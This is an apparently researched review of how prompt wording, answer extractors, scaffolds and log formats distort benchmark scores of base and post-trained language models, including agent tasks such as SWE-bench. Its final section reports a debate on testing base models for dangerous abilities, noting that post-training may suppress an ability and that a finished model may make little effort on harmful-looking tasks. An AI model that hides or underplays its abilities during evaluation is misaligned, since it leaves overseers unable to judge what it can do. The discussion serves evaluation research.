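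However, they list "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this is the position of the correct answer, the classifier could have used it to raise the score unfairly. Suppose Llama always chooses the letter A, which would explain why its letter scores are close to chance. The classifier could then pick letter scoring whenever A is correct and full-text scoring otherwise. On PIQA this would give

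$$0.516 + 0.484 \times 0.812 = 0.909$$

or 90.9%, and the same calculation for HellaSwag gives 83.9%. Both are within half a point of the reported scores. This doesn't prove that the classifier worked this way, but it makes the gains poor evidence of ability that a single form had missed.

Developers also have reasons to choose flattering prompts. Biderman and colleagues point out that companies use scores as advertising, and that outsiders can't check the scores of a model that is never released. They also suspect that the published ARC scores of some Mistral and Llama models came from letter scoring, which the developers' reports did not mention. If so, anyone who compared those scores with another model's full-text scores was comparing results from two different scoring methods.

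### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that prompt sensitivity comes largely from rigid scoring. They tested seven instruct models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in wording and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. They then compared the usual automatic scores with the judgments of a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

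On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's score under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 2.5, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

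For multiple-choice tests, however, this comparison changes both how the model answers and how the answer is scored. The usual method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read a response that the model had written. The results show that written answers can be much steadier than option probabilities, but not that an extractor had misread the same answers.

The comparison on MATH is cleaner because both methods score written responses. A program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the language model judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. A program can therefore sometimes replace the judge if it handles the different ways of writing an answer.

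Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each test. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were answered correctly with all 12 templates or incorrectly with all 12. On GPQA-Diamond, only 52% were.

The argument is weaker for base models, which the study did not include. A judge that can find answers in unexpected places still can't find one that the model never gave. For example, many of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses in Wang and colleagues' tests probably never reached an answer.

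Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at the probabilities directly, using small models such as Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a model's internal states for two prompts that mean the same, and let $y$ be the first token of the correct answer. For states that are close together, the change in the log-probability of $y$ is approximately limited by

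$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \; \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor is how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the state, and the second is the distance between the states. In Llama-3.2-3B, that distance grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu conclude that the model spreads apart prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them, so its predictions for those prompts can differ.

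A high limit allows for a large change but doesn't show that one occurs, and the approximation becomes unreliable when the states are far apart. The team also found more direct evidence: the template usually had more influence than the question on the *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This may not affect accuracy, since a template that raised the logits of all four option letters equally would leave the model's choice the same. But it shows that wording affects the model's predictions as well as how its answers are read.

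### Answers that the extractor misses

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) isolates the effect of the answer extractor by scoring the same outputs more than once. The study compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. Researchers often report that this training also improves scores in other subjects, and take this as a sign that the model has learned something general.

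On an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its trained version put the letter B in a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics. Both were right, but a scoring program that accepts only boxed answers would count only the trained model's.

To measure this effect, Lyu scored each set of outputs with an extractor $h$ copied from public code and with a fixed extractor $\omega$. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in the box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or in a few other explicit places. If it finds none, it counts the item as wrong. Let $B_h$ and $T_h$ be the accuracies of the base model and the trained model with extractor $h$, and $B_\omega$ and $T_\omega$ their accuracies with the fixed one. The *reported gain* from training, $G_h$, and the gain with the fixed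 extractor, $G_\omega$, are

$$G_h = T_h - B_h, \qquad G_\omega = T_\omega - B_\omega$$

The *format gain* is the difference between them, $D = G_h - G_\omega$. Over many comparisons, the share of the reported gain that comes from format is

$$\text{format share} = \frac{\sum D}{\sum G_h}$$

For the Qwen2.5-7B pair on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain is 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The difference of 20.8 points is the format gain, which makes up 68% of the reported gain.

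Lyu ran seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a trained version of it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each appeared in two pairs, with a different trained version each time. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B each appeared in one. The main result comes from four of the pairs, because the DeepSeek pair showed no clear gain outside mathematics and the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model ran to the token limit on almost every question.

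For these four, Lyu combined 46 comparisons on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. Across six of the seven pairs, among responses with an answer that the fixed extractor could read, the trained models used the box in 58% and the base models in 27%.

The choice of answer extractor can change a base model's score greatly. When Lyu asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B for boxed answers to MMLU questions, its outputs scored 24.0% with a box-only extractor and 53.6% with the fixed one. One of its trained versions scored 55.8% and 57.4%. The box-only extractor therefore understated the base model's score by about 30 points and the trained model's by less than 2.

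Other public extractors gave quite different gains for the Qwen2.5-7B pair on ARC-Challenge:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box, then answers stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

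The last result is negative because the trained model put its answers in the box, while simple-evals, a set of tests from OpenAI, requires a different format that these prompts did not specify. Even the fixed extractor probably overstates the gain here. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, often because the model had written out the chosen option on a line by itself, but in only 7 of the trained model's. Independent readers judged both models to be 90% accurate on a sample of 80 questions, so there is no sign of a real gain.

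An extractor can also find answers where there are none. The extractor from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project for training base models by reinforcement learning, returns the whole response if it finds no boxed answer. Lyu's scoring then used the first character, so a response that began with the word "Answer" counted as choosing option A. About 7% of the base models' outputs on these three tests earned credit through this fallback. Some of them may have contained the right answer, but the first character was a poor indicator of whether they did.

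### Testing the 82% figure

Lyu included in the main result only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. This tends to select cases where the extractor was most misleading, just as picking the best of many prompts tends to select a lucky one. Including every comparison with a readable answer and a nonzero reported gain lowers the share of the gain due to format to 75%, which is still most of it.

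The fixed extractor could also have favoured one of the models. To check this, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read 2,720 responses without being given the correct answers or the name of the model that wrote each response, and a third model settled disagreements. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference from 82% was due to chance. When the fixed extractor read a letter, the language models read the same one in 98.6% of cases. No person has checked the responses, so an error that all the readers share could still affect the result.

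The wording of the prompt also affects the format share, which was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed letter and 86% when it did not. In an earlier trial that asked for the box differently, one pair of models had a format share of only 31% on MMLU. Even there, most of the gain seems to have come from giving readable answers more often. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model, but when they did give one, the two were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%.

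The format share counts a model that starts giving answers as one whose answers have improved. In that trial, much of the improvement probably came from completing more responses. The comparison is not quite fair, because each model may have answered the questions that were easiest for it. Still, the 31% understates how much of the gain came from something other than added knowledge.

The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a method called DAPO. Their format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had declared before the test that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. When asked to box its answers, the base model did so in 99.2% of responses, so there were few unboxed answers for the extractor to miss.

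That explanation covers only two of the nine comparisons, each with a gain of 6.4 points as reported and 5.8 points with the fixed extractor. The other seven used the prompt that had no instruction to box the answer. In those, the MATH extractor found an answer in at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. The fixed extractor read most of the responses and found real gains of 10 to 13 points, which happened to be about the same size as the gains measured with the MATH extractor. The low share is therefore partly a coincidence. The effect of size also can't be separated from that of the training method with a single pair.

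These figures do not show how much of any published gain comes from format, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied the box-reading extractors to tests for which the extractors' developers had not used them. Nearly all of the reported gain comes from extractors that look in the box first. With the Qwen2.5-Math code, which also reads letters in the text, the format share falls to 56%. But the same error could occur elsewhere. In 18 recent releases of reasoning models, Lyu found 17 sets of results on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics and code, and at least 13 of them depended on reading answers from generated text.

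### Baselines that start too low

If a test understates a base model, later training can seem to help more than it did. In a 2025 essay, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with scores from the models' developers and other evaluations. Most of the papers reported lower scores for the base models. The essay lists answer formats, methods of extracting answers and sampling settings among the likely causes. In several cases, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the base model had in another evaluation.

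One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues, reported that even rewards unrelated to correct answers could improve a model. It scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% on MATH500 before training. Lyu notes that a reward for merely producing a boxed expression raised this by 13.8 points, to about 63%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), had measured 64.3% for the same model without training, so the reward may have done little more than correct a problem with the original test.

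But a higher score in another study does not prove that the gain was false. A better test might raise the trained model's score by the same 15 points and leave the gain intact. When a reader raised this objection, the authors agreed that testing all the models in the same way would be better, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They asked researchers to publish the individual responses so that others could score both models again. The essay gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains, but without the trained models or their outputs, it cannot show how much of each gain would remain.

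Even with a fair baseline, a small gain may come from chance in training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the added parameters. Their starting model had already been post-trained, but chance can affect any comparison of a model before and after training.

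The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The lowest-scoring version also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. These omissions may not explain the whole drop, because the scoring program looked for the answer elsewhere when the line was missing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that, with this much variation, they would need about 11 training runs of each version to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points.

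## Why base models score low on tasks with tools and many steps

On an exam question, a program reads the model's response once, after the model has finished. In a task with tools, a scaffold has to read every response while the model is still working. If the scaffold cannot find a command in a response, it runs nothing, and the model has to continue from an error message. A formatting error that would make the model fail one exam question can therefore make it fail a whole task.

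### What the task demands besides a solution

Suppose a model has to fix a program that misreads dates. It has to start work after reading the bug report, although bug reports on the web are usually followed by comments from other users. It has to write each command in the required format and then stop so that the scaffold can insert the real output. A base model may invent the output instead, because commands and their output often appear together in its training data. The model also has to use the real output, try something else when a command fails, and submit its fix. It could know exactly which line is wrong and still score zero because it never submitted a fix.

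Recovering from failed commands is hard even for trained agents. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved this ability, but it was still the weakest of those measured.

Base models can fail at a single tool call. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on BFCL. Each question gives a request and a function description, and the model has to write one call to the function with exactly the right values. The base models averaged 1.5% with a chat template and no examples, and 1.7% with examples and no template, although the same change of prompt raised their average on HumanEval from 12.8% to 31.5%. The official instruct versions averaged 85.0% on BFCL.

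Rank and colleagues then gave AI agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train each base model for a particular test. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, well above the 67% of Google's instruct version, and another brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%. Much of what the models lacked was probably knowledge of the format of a function call, since a short training run is unlikely to teach a model to understand ordinary requests. But the agents could use any training data except the test questions, so they may also have taught the models how to turn a request into the right values for a function call.

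### How small errors add up

Let $q$ be the chance that the scaffold can read a given turn. If errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ turns of a run are readable is

$$P(\text{no unreadable turn}) = q^n$$

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured how often this happened with a model of their own at two stages of pretraining. They also measured how often its tool calls were valid, which is a stricter requirement. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to their figures:

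| Measure and stage | Share of successes | All of 10 turns | All of 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable turns, stage 1 | 88.8% | 31% | 3% |
| Readable turns, stage 2 | 99.4% | 94% | 84% |
| Valid tool calls, stage 1 | 79.8% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Valid tool calls, stage 2 | 97.1% | 74% | 41% |

Raising the share of readable turns by 11 percentage points triples the share of ten-turn runs without an error. This may be why a base model can look adequate on single questions but hopeless as an agent.

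The calculation is rough because many scaffolds report an error and let the model try again. If the model in the first row recovered from half of its unreadable turns, 56% of its ten-turn runs would survive. Errors also tend to cluster. If all the unreadable turns fell in the same few runs, as many as 89% of the runs could have none.

Poor decisions compound in the same way as formatting errors. A model that makes a sensible decision 89% of the time will make ten in a row only 31% of the time. A low score on a long task therefore doesn't show whether the failures were caused by the format or by the decisions.

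### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published an early measurement of the gap in 2024. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including building simple web servers, repairing faulty computer systems and answering questions with the help of a web browser. The simple scaffold offered only two tools, one for running Bash commands and one for running Python code. The base model's prompt included a demonstration of an agent at work.

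The base model succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the tasks, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR compares this gain to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. Further work on the tools, the prompts and the choice of actions raised the score only to 38%, and that increase was not statistically significant.

GPQA questions made up a fifth of the total weight. If they kept their usual four options, an agent that guessed on them and failed everything else would also have scored 5%. The base model did so badly that its score is a poor measure of how much it knew.

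METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and expects that more effort would have narrowed the gap. The choice of tasks may also have widened it, because for some kinds of task the team first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the tasks only if that agent had some success.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, however, found that the base and post-trained models had almost the same average score on multiple-choice exam questions. A lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the base model's 5% score as an agent. But multiple-choice exams don't test whether a model can plan, use results or recover from mistakes, so post-training could still have taught GPT-4 some of those skills.

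The 2022 paper that introduced ReAct found a similar gap between prompting and fine-tuning. In ReAct, a format many scaffolds still use, a model alternates between written thoughts, actions and the results of those actions. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM, ReAct prompts did worse than simpler prompts on questions that require several facts. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 records of successful attempts, ReAct became the best of the methods. Prompting had clearly understated what these models could do after a modest amount of training, though 3,000 records are enough to teach a model something about searching as well as the format.

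### Writing the task as a log to continue

These early base models were probably trained on few records of agents at work. Many recent ones were trained on a lot of them, and Qin and colleagues tested whether such models could act as agents without further training. Their method, ASAP, rewrites the scaffold's text as a document that a base model can continue.

ASAP uses no chat template or system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a chat). In each step of the log, the model writes its thinking under a Markdown heading, then writes a command between XML tags (labels that mark where a piece of text begins and ends). The scaffold stops the model at the closing tag and runs the command, and the output follows between another pair of tags. A run can have at most 30 steps.

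When the base model takes over, the log already contains three steps from an instruct model's attempt at the same task. Every base model gets the same three, and the team checked that the steps did not reveal the solution.

ASAP also gives the model one chance to recover from each of two common failures. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the program rejects the submission and adds a hint that the task requires an edit. If the model keeps issuing the same command, the program skips the repetition and suggests a different approach. If either failure happens again, the run ends.

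The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the website GitHub. An attempt succeeds if the repaired program passes the project's tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus of questions that require a search through many documents. Each model had eight attempts at every task. Except where the heading states otherwise, these are the percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt:

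| Base model | SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench, SWE-agent, at least once in eight | SWE-bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
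| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

All six models solved real problems, and the best solved more than a third of those in SWE-bench on a single attempt. The weaker models were very unreliable. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but it solved no problem all eight times, while MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 of the 500 every time. The scaffold also affected scores, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands than with SWE-agent.

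With ASAP, the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved more than half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at least once. This conflicts with a common view, stated in *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), that base models score close to zero on the benchmark even with many attempts because they cannot operate the scaffold. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was one of the ten base models in that study. The claim may well hold for ordinary scaffolds, but not for every way of presenting the task.

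Some of the successes could come from memory, because the problems and their fixes are public. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 runs for attempts to look up answers on the internet and found them in only 0.07%. This rules out such lookups as an important factor, but a model that had seen a fix during pretraining would not need to look it up.

### The effect of the format

To measure what each part of the method contributed, the team gave two models three attempts at each of 100 SWE-bench problems. These are the percentages solved on a single attempt with SWE-agent:

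| Format of the log | Opening steps supplied | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 3 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Markdown | 3 | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| XML | 3 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Markdown with XML | 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| Markdown with XML | 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| Markdown with XML | 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |

Many programs use JSON, a strict data format, for tool calls. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solves almost none of the software repair problems with JSON, but a third of them with Markdown and XML. The model, problems and tools are the same, so the JSON score understates what the model can do by at least 29 percentage points.

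JSON probably does so badly because it makes code awkward to write. A command that spans several lines has to fit inside one quoted string, with every line break and quotation mark escaped, and a single missing escape can make the whole turn unreadable. XML tags only need to go before and after the command, and the code between them can be written as it would be in an ordinary file.

### Whether the opening steps give too much help

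The three opening steps raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 9 points and MiMo-V2.5's by 14. Qin and colleagues compare these steps to few-shot examples, because they show the model what a turn looks like and how the work proceeds. If the steps did only that, the whole gain would come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

The opening steps come from a stronger model's attempt at the same problem, and they may show the layout of the project or the contents of a relevant file. Finding the right file in a large project is part of the task, so a model that can repair a fault only when shown the right file would get credit for more than it can do. The team limited the openings to three steps because longer ones sometimes contained parts of the solution.

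The team also replaced the openings with a new set written by GLM-5.3-Flash, and no score changed by more than 3 points, so the result does not depend on one particular set of openings. Both sets could still contain useful hints, because another capable model working on the same problem would probably look at many of the same files.

A better test would take the opening from a problem in a different project. It would show the same format and way of working without revealing where the fault is. The gain would come from elicitation if scores stayed at 33% and 42%, and from help with the task if they fell back to 24% and 28%.

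Most of the two models' performance does not depend on the opening, since they still solved 24% and 28% of the problems without it. They may have needed ASAP's two hints, but those hints are the same for every problem and contain nothing about the fault.

### What further training adds

To see how much ability ASAP had missed, the team fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them with SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench problems:

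| Model | Base, single attempt | Base, at least once in eight | Fine-tuned, single attempt | Fine-tuned, at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 53.2 |

The two weaker models gained about 12 points from fine-tuning and the two stronger ones about 3. For the stronger models, a good prompt seems to have helped nearly as much as fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned models apparently worked without the three opening steps. If those steps added about 9 points to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score, as they did on the smaller set of problems, its real gain from training was closer to 12 points than to 3.

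After fine-tuning, the weaker models solved more problems in three attempts than they had in eight attempts before, so the training did more than make their usual successes a little more frequent. It may have brought out ability that ASAP had missed, but a model can also learn a lot about repairing software from 70,000 examples.

The developers' own post-trained versions scored higher still. The released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 49.4% of the problems, compared with 34.2% for its base version, and the released MiMo-V2.5 solved 74.0%, compared with 37.7%. The released versions used the ordinary scaffold, unlike the base versions, so these differences reflect both training and setup.

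Part of the gap comes from runs that ended without any change to the code. This happened in 34.7% of runs with the base version of MiMo-V2.5, but only 1.6% with the released version. When the base version did change the code, it solved the problem 57.7% of the time. If it had changed the code as often as the released version, with the same success rate, it would have solved 56.8% of the problems, closing 19 points of the 36-point gap. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same calculation accounts for only 4 of 15 points, so most of its gap comes from worse repairs.

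These figures probably overstate how much a better interface could help. The problems on which a model never changed the code are likely harder than the others. An empty result can also come from an inability to find a fix, and many of MiMo's came after long, repetitive searches through the project. After a failed test, its base version made a valid new edit 28% of the time, compared with 57% for the released version. Some of that difference may come from a habit that a prompt could change, but it may also reflect a weaker ability to interpret the failed test.

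### When the commands work and the task still fails

The strongest evidence for a real lack of ability comes from a 30-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues trained themselves and tested with ASAP at several points in pretraining. Stage 2 added examples of instruction following and questions with answers to the training data, but no records of agents, which were added in Stage 3.

| Share of runs or turns | End of stage 2 | End of stage 3 |
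|---|---|---|
| Readable turns | 99.4% | still high |
| Runs that ended with a usable change to the code | 36.3% | 63.9% |
| Runs that solved the problem | 10.2% | 27.3% |

Unreadable turns explain very little of the model's failure at the end of stage 2. By then the scaffold could read nearly every turn, and 97% of tool calls were valid, yet the model solved only a tenth of the problems. If errors were independent and every run had 30 turns, 84% of runs would have had no unreadable turn. Even if all the successes came from those runs, their success rate would be only about 12%.

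In stage 3, the model edited files and ran tests more often, and it got stuck in loops less often. In the later part of that stage, its score on the team's usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and code barely changed, while its ASAP score rose by more than 4 points. This suggests that the model learned something from the agent records about how to do the work.

But stage 3 also trained the model to handle longer text, with passages of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in stage 2. A run with many commands and long outputs can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. The team used a technique called YaRN to extend the earlier model's range, but a model extended this way may still fail to use text from the start of a run. The improvement could come from the agent records, the longer passages or both. To separate these effects, the team would have to train one copy of the model on long ordinary documents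 and another on short agent records.

Under either explanation, the stage 2 model's low score was largely accurate. A model that cannot keep track of a long task is limited in practice, even if it could fix the same fault in a short program. But the explanations lead to different predictions about shorter tasks, where a model limited only by task length should do much better.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends what agents can do

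Experiments on mathematics by Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. This might not hold for agents, because an agent gets new information at each step and can combine it in ways that repeated single answers cannot. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k for runs that can use the tool at most $T$ times.

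The model they call "base" is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. Their results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to such a model, but not how much of a true base model's shortfall comes from the interface.

The only tool was a search over ten paragraphs. The most interesting questions, called bridge questions, require two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the model first has to find the director's name and then search for it. The team trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on expert records and another by reinforcement learning, using the same 200 problems for both. Each version then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new bridge questions, with up to five searches per attempt:

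| Version | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3% | 77% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 27.4% | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% |

On these tasks, unlike in the mathematics results, the trained model scored slightly lower than the base model with few attempts and overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do.

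The evidence for this is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and the starting model solved one that the trained model never did. Six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a question, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger, because the version trained with reinforcement learning did better on nine of the ten questions where the two versions differed.

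The team itself describes the effect of training as a shift of probability towards strategies that the starting model already had, which also suggests that training did not add a new ability. On all five questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model had found the linking name but failed to use it properly in the next search. If the team's description is right, the starting model might have solved those questions with enough further attempts.

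A side result shows that allowing more steps can lower the score of a model that doesn't stop when it should. On questions that compare two things, the starting model solved 31.6% on a single attempt when it could search at most twice, but only 18.6% when it could search up to five times. After reinforcement learning, the score fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. Over 64 attempts, the starting model reached 82% with either limit. The extra searches made it less reliable but didn't much change which questions it could solve.

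The wider literature has not settled whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that those limits mostly remain after reinforcement learning, because models learn from their own attempts, have too many possible actions and rarely get a reward. It also describes a method, RL-PLUS, that it says does go beyond them. The experiment on bridge questions is too narrow to decide between these views, because it used one small model and one search tool.

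### Tests that do not run the agent

Developers can avoid most interface failures by turning records of successful agent runs into ordinary test questions. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) did this for software engineering and online research. At the time, the researchers, some of whom also worked on ASAP, had concluded that testing base models on complete agent tasks was not feasible.

A typical APTBench question gives the model a task and the first steps of a successful attempt, and the model must choose the best next step or write the next command. In other questions, it must find a fault in the code or choose the fix that works. Most prompts include three solved examples. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on research.

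The team compared base models' scores with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their instruct versions. General tests predicted those scores poorly. Six base models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, but their SWE-bench scores differed by 30 points after post-training. APTBench scores had a much stronger positive correlation with the SWE-bench results. The correlation was stronger still when the team left out the questions with the longest texts, perhaps because some base models handle long texts badly.

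A correlation across models does not make each score accurate. The largest GLM-4.5 base model scored 0.0% on writing the next command in a software repair, while a smaller model in the same family scored 27.0%. But with ASAP, GLM-4.5 solved 16% to 20% of complete SWE-bench problems, which requires many correct commands, so the zero is almost certainly an interface failure. An answer also counts as correct only if it matches the recorded command exactly, so the model could lose credit for a different command that works just as well.

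Other questions may be too hard or have flawed answer keys. No base model scored above 34% on a task that involved finding the faulty piece of code among four, where guessing would score 25%. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and found some whose official answer was wrong or was not the only correct one.

They propose to build questions around the moment when an agent's work starts to pass the tests. Let $P_{\leq T}$ be all the changes to the code up to step $T$ of a successful run, and let $V$ be 1 if the project's tests accept them and 0 otherwise. The *decisive step* is

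$$T^* = \min\{T : V(P_{\leq T}) = 1\}$$

The team gives the base model everything the agent did before that step. They then measure how much probability the model assigns to the agent's decisive action, whether it can pick that action from four options, and whether it can write a continuation that passes the tests. The continuation doesn't have to match the recorded solution.

Ranking ten base models by this last measure, with 16 attempts, gave almost the same order as ranking their post-trained versions by SWE-bench Verified score. The rank correlation was 0.988, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.964 for the probability of the decisive action and 0.903 for the multiple-choice version. For HumanEval, it was −0.394, which is not clearly different from zero with only ten models.

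This is good evidence that the decisive step is useful for choosing which base model to train further. As a measure of what a base model can do by itself, it has the same problem as ASAP's opening steps, but worse, because a frontier agent has found the right file, worked out the cause and perhaps written most of the repair before the base model takes over.

APTBench has a related gap, because its questions about the next step always continue a competent agent's work. In a real task, a base model that makes a mistake has to notice it in the record of its own steps and correct it. A model could choose the best next step every time in another agent's successful run and still fail to recover from its own first bad command.

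## What a low base-model score can and cannot show

Some safety researchers want developers to test base models for dangerous abilities, even though base models do badly on many tests. They worry that post-training can suppress an ability without removing it. A developer that tested only the finished model would miss the ability, and a user could later bring it out with a clever prompt or some fine-tuning.

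### The proposal and its critics

Researchers debated this proposal online in 2024. A supporter compared post-training to training a chess program with rewards for keeping games close and penalties for winning. The program would lose every game, so its results wouldn't show how well it could play. It might become a better player, because losing narrowly takes skill. A test before this training would show the ability it started with, but not any it gained during it.

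Critics replied that developers usually want models that write software and work as agents, so their training is more like rewarding the chess program for winning. Base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks, as METR found with GPT-4, and the critics expected that much better prompts would not change this. They accepted that a finished model might refuse tasks that look harmful, such as work on biological weapons, or make little effort on them. For those tasks, they recommended testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to do its best on every request.

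Supporters answered that some abilities suit a completion format better than a chat format. Chess is an example, since most written games are in PGN. One supporter agreed that a helpful-only model would score higher than a base model, perhaps much higher, but was uneasy about creating such a model at all.

The two sides were partly discussing different abilities. A base model may be reasonable to test on chess moves but poorly suited to a test of repairing software over 30 steps.

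### Recognising who wrote a text

Supporters also pointed to an ability that seemed to be hidden in chat models. Users of GPT-4's base model reported that it could work out who had written a draft. In one case, while continuing a programmer's unfinished blog post, it produced a link that contained her name. The finished GPT-4 often declined to answer speculative questions, so someone testing that version might never have seen this ability. But such anecdotes don't show how often the base model named the wrong person.

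In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured a related ability in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. The score measured how well a model's preference for the answer "AI" separated the two kinds of text, so a general tendency to answer "AI" did not affect it. With the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than the base version in 14 of 18 comparisons. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Gemma 3 12B preferred "AI" more strongly for an AI text than for a human one about 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the post-trained version.

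This is some evidence that post-training can hide an ability, but most of these base models would have been a poor way to check for one. Many of their scores were close to chance, although simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated the articles and summaries almost perfectly. Sixteen labelled examples improved most of the models, both base and post-trained, but did not close the gap between the two groups.

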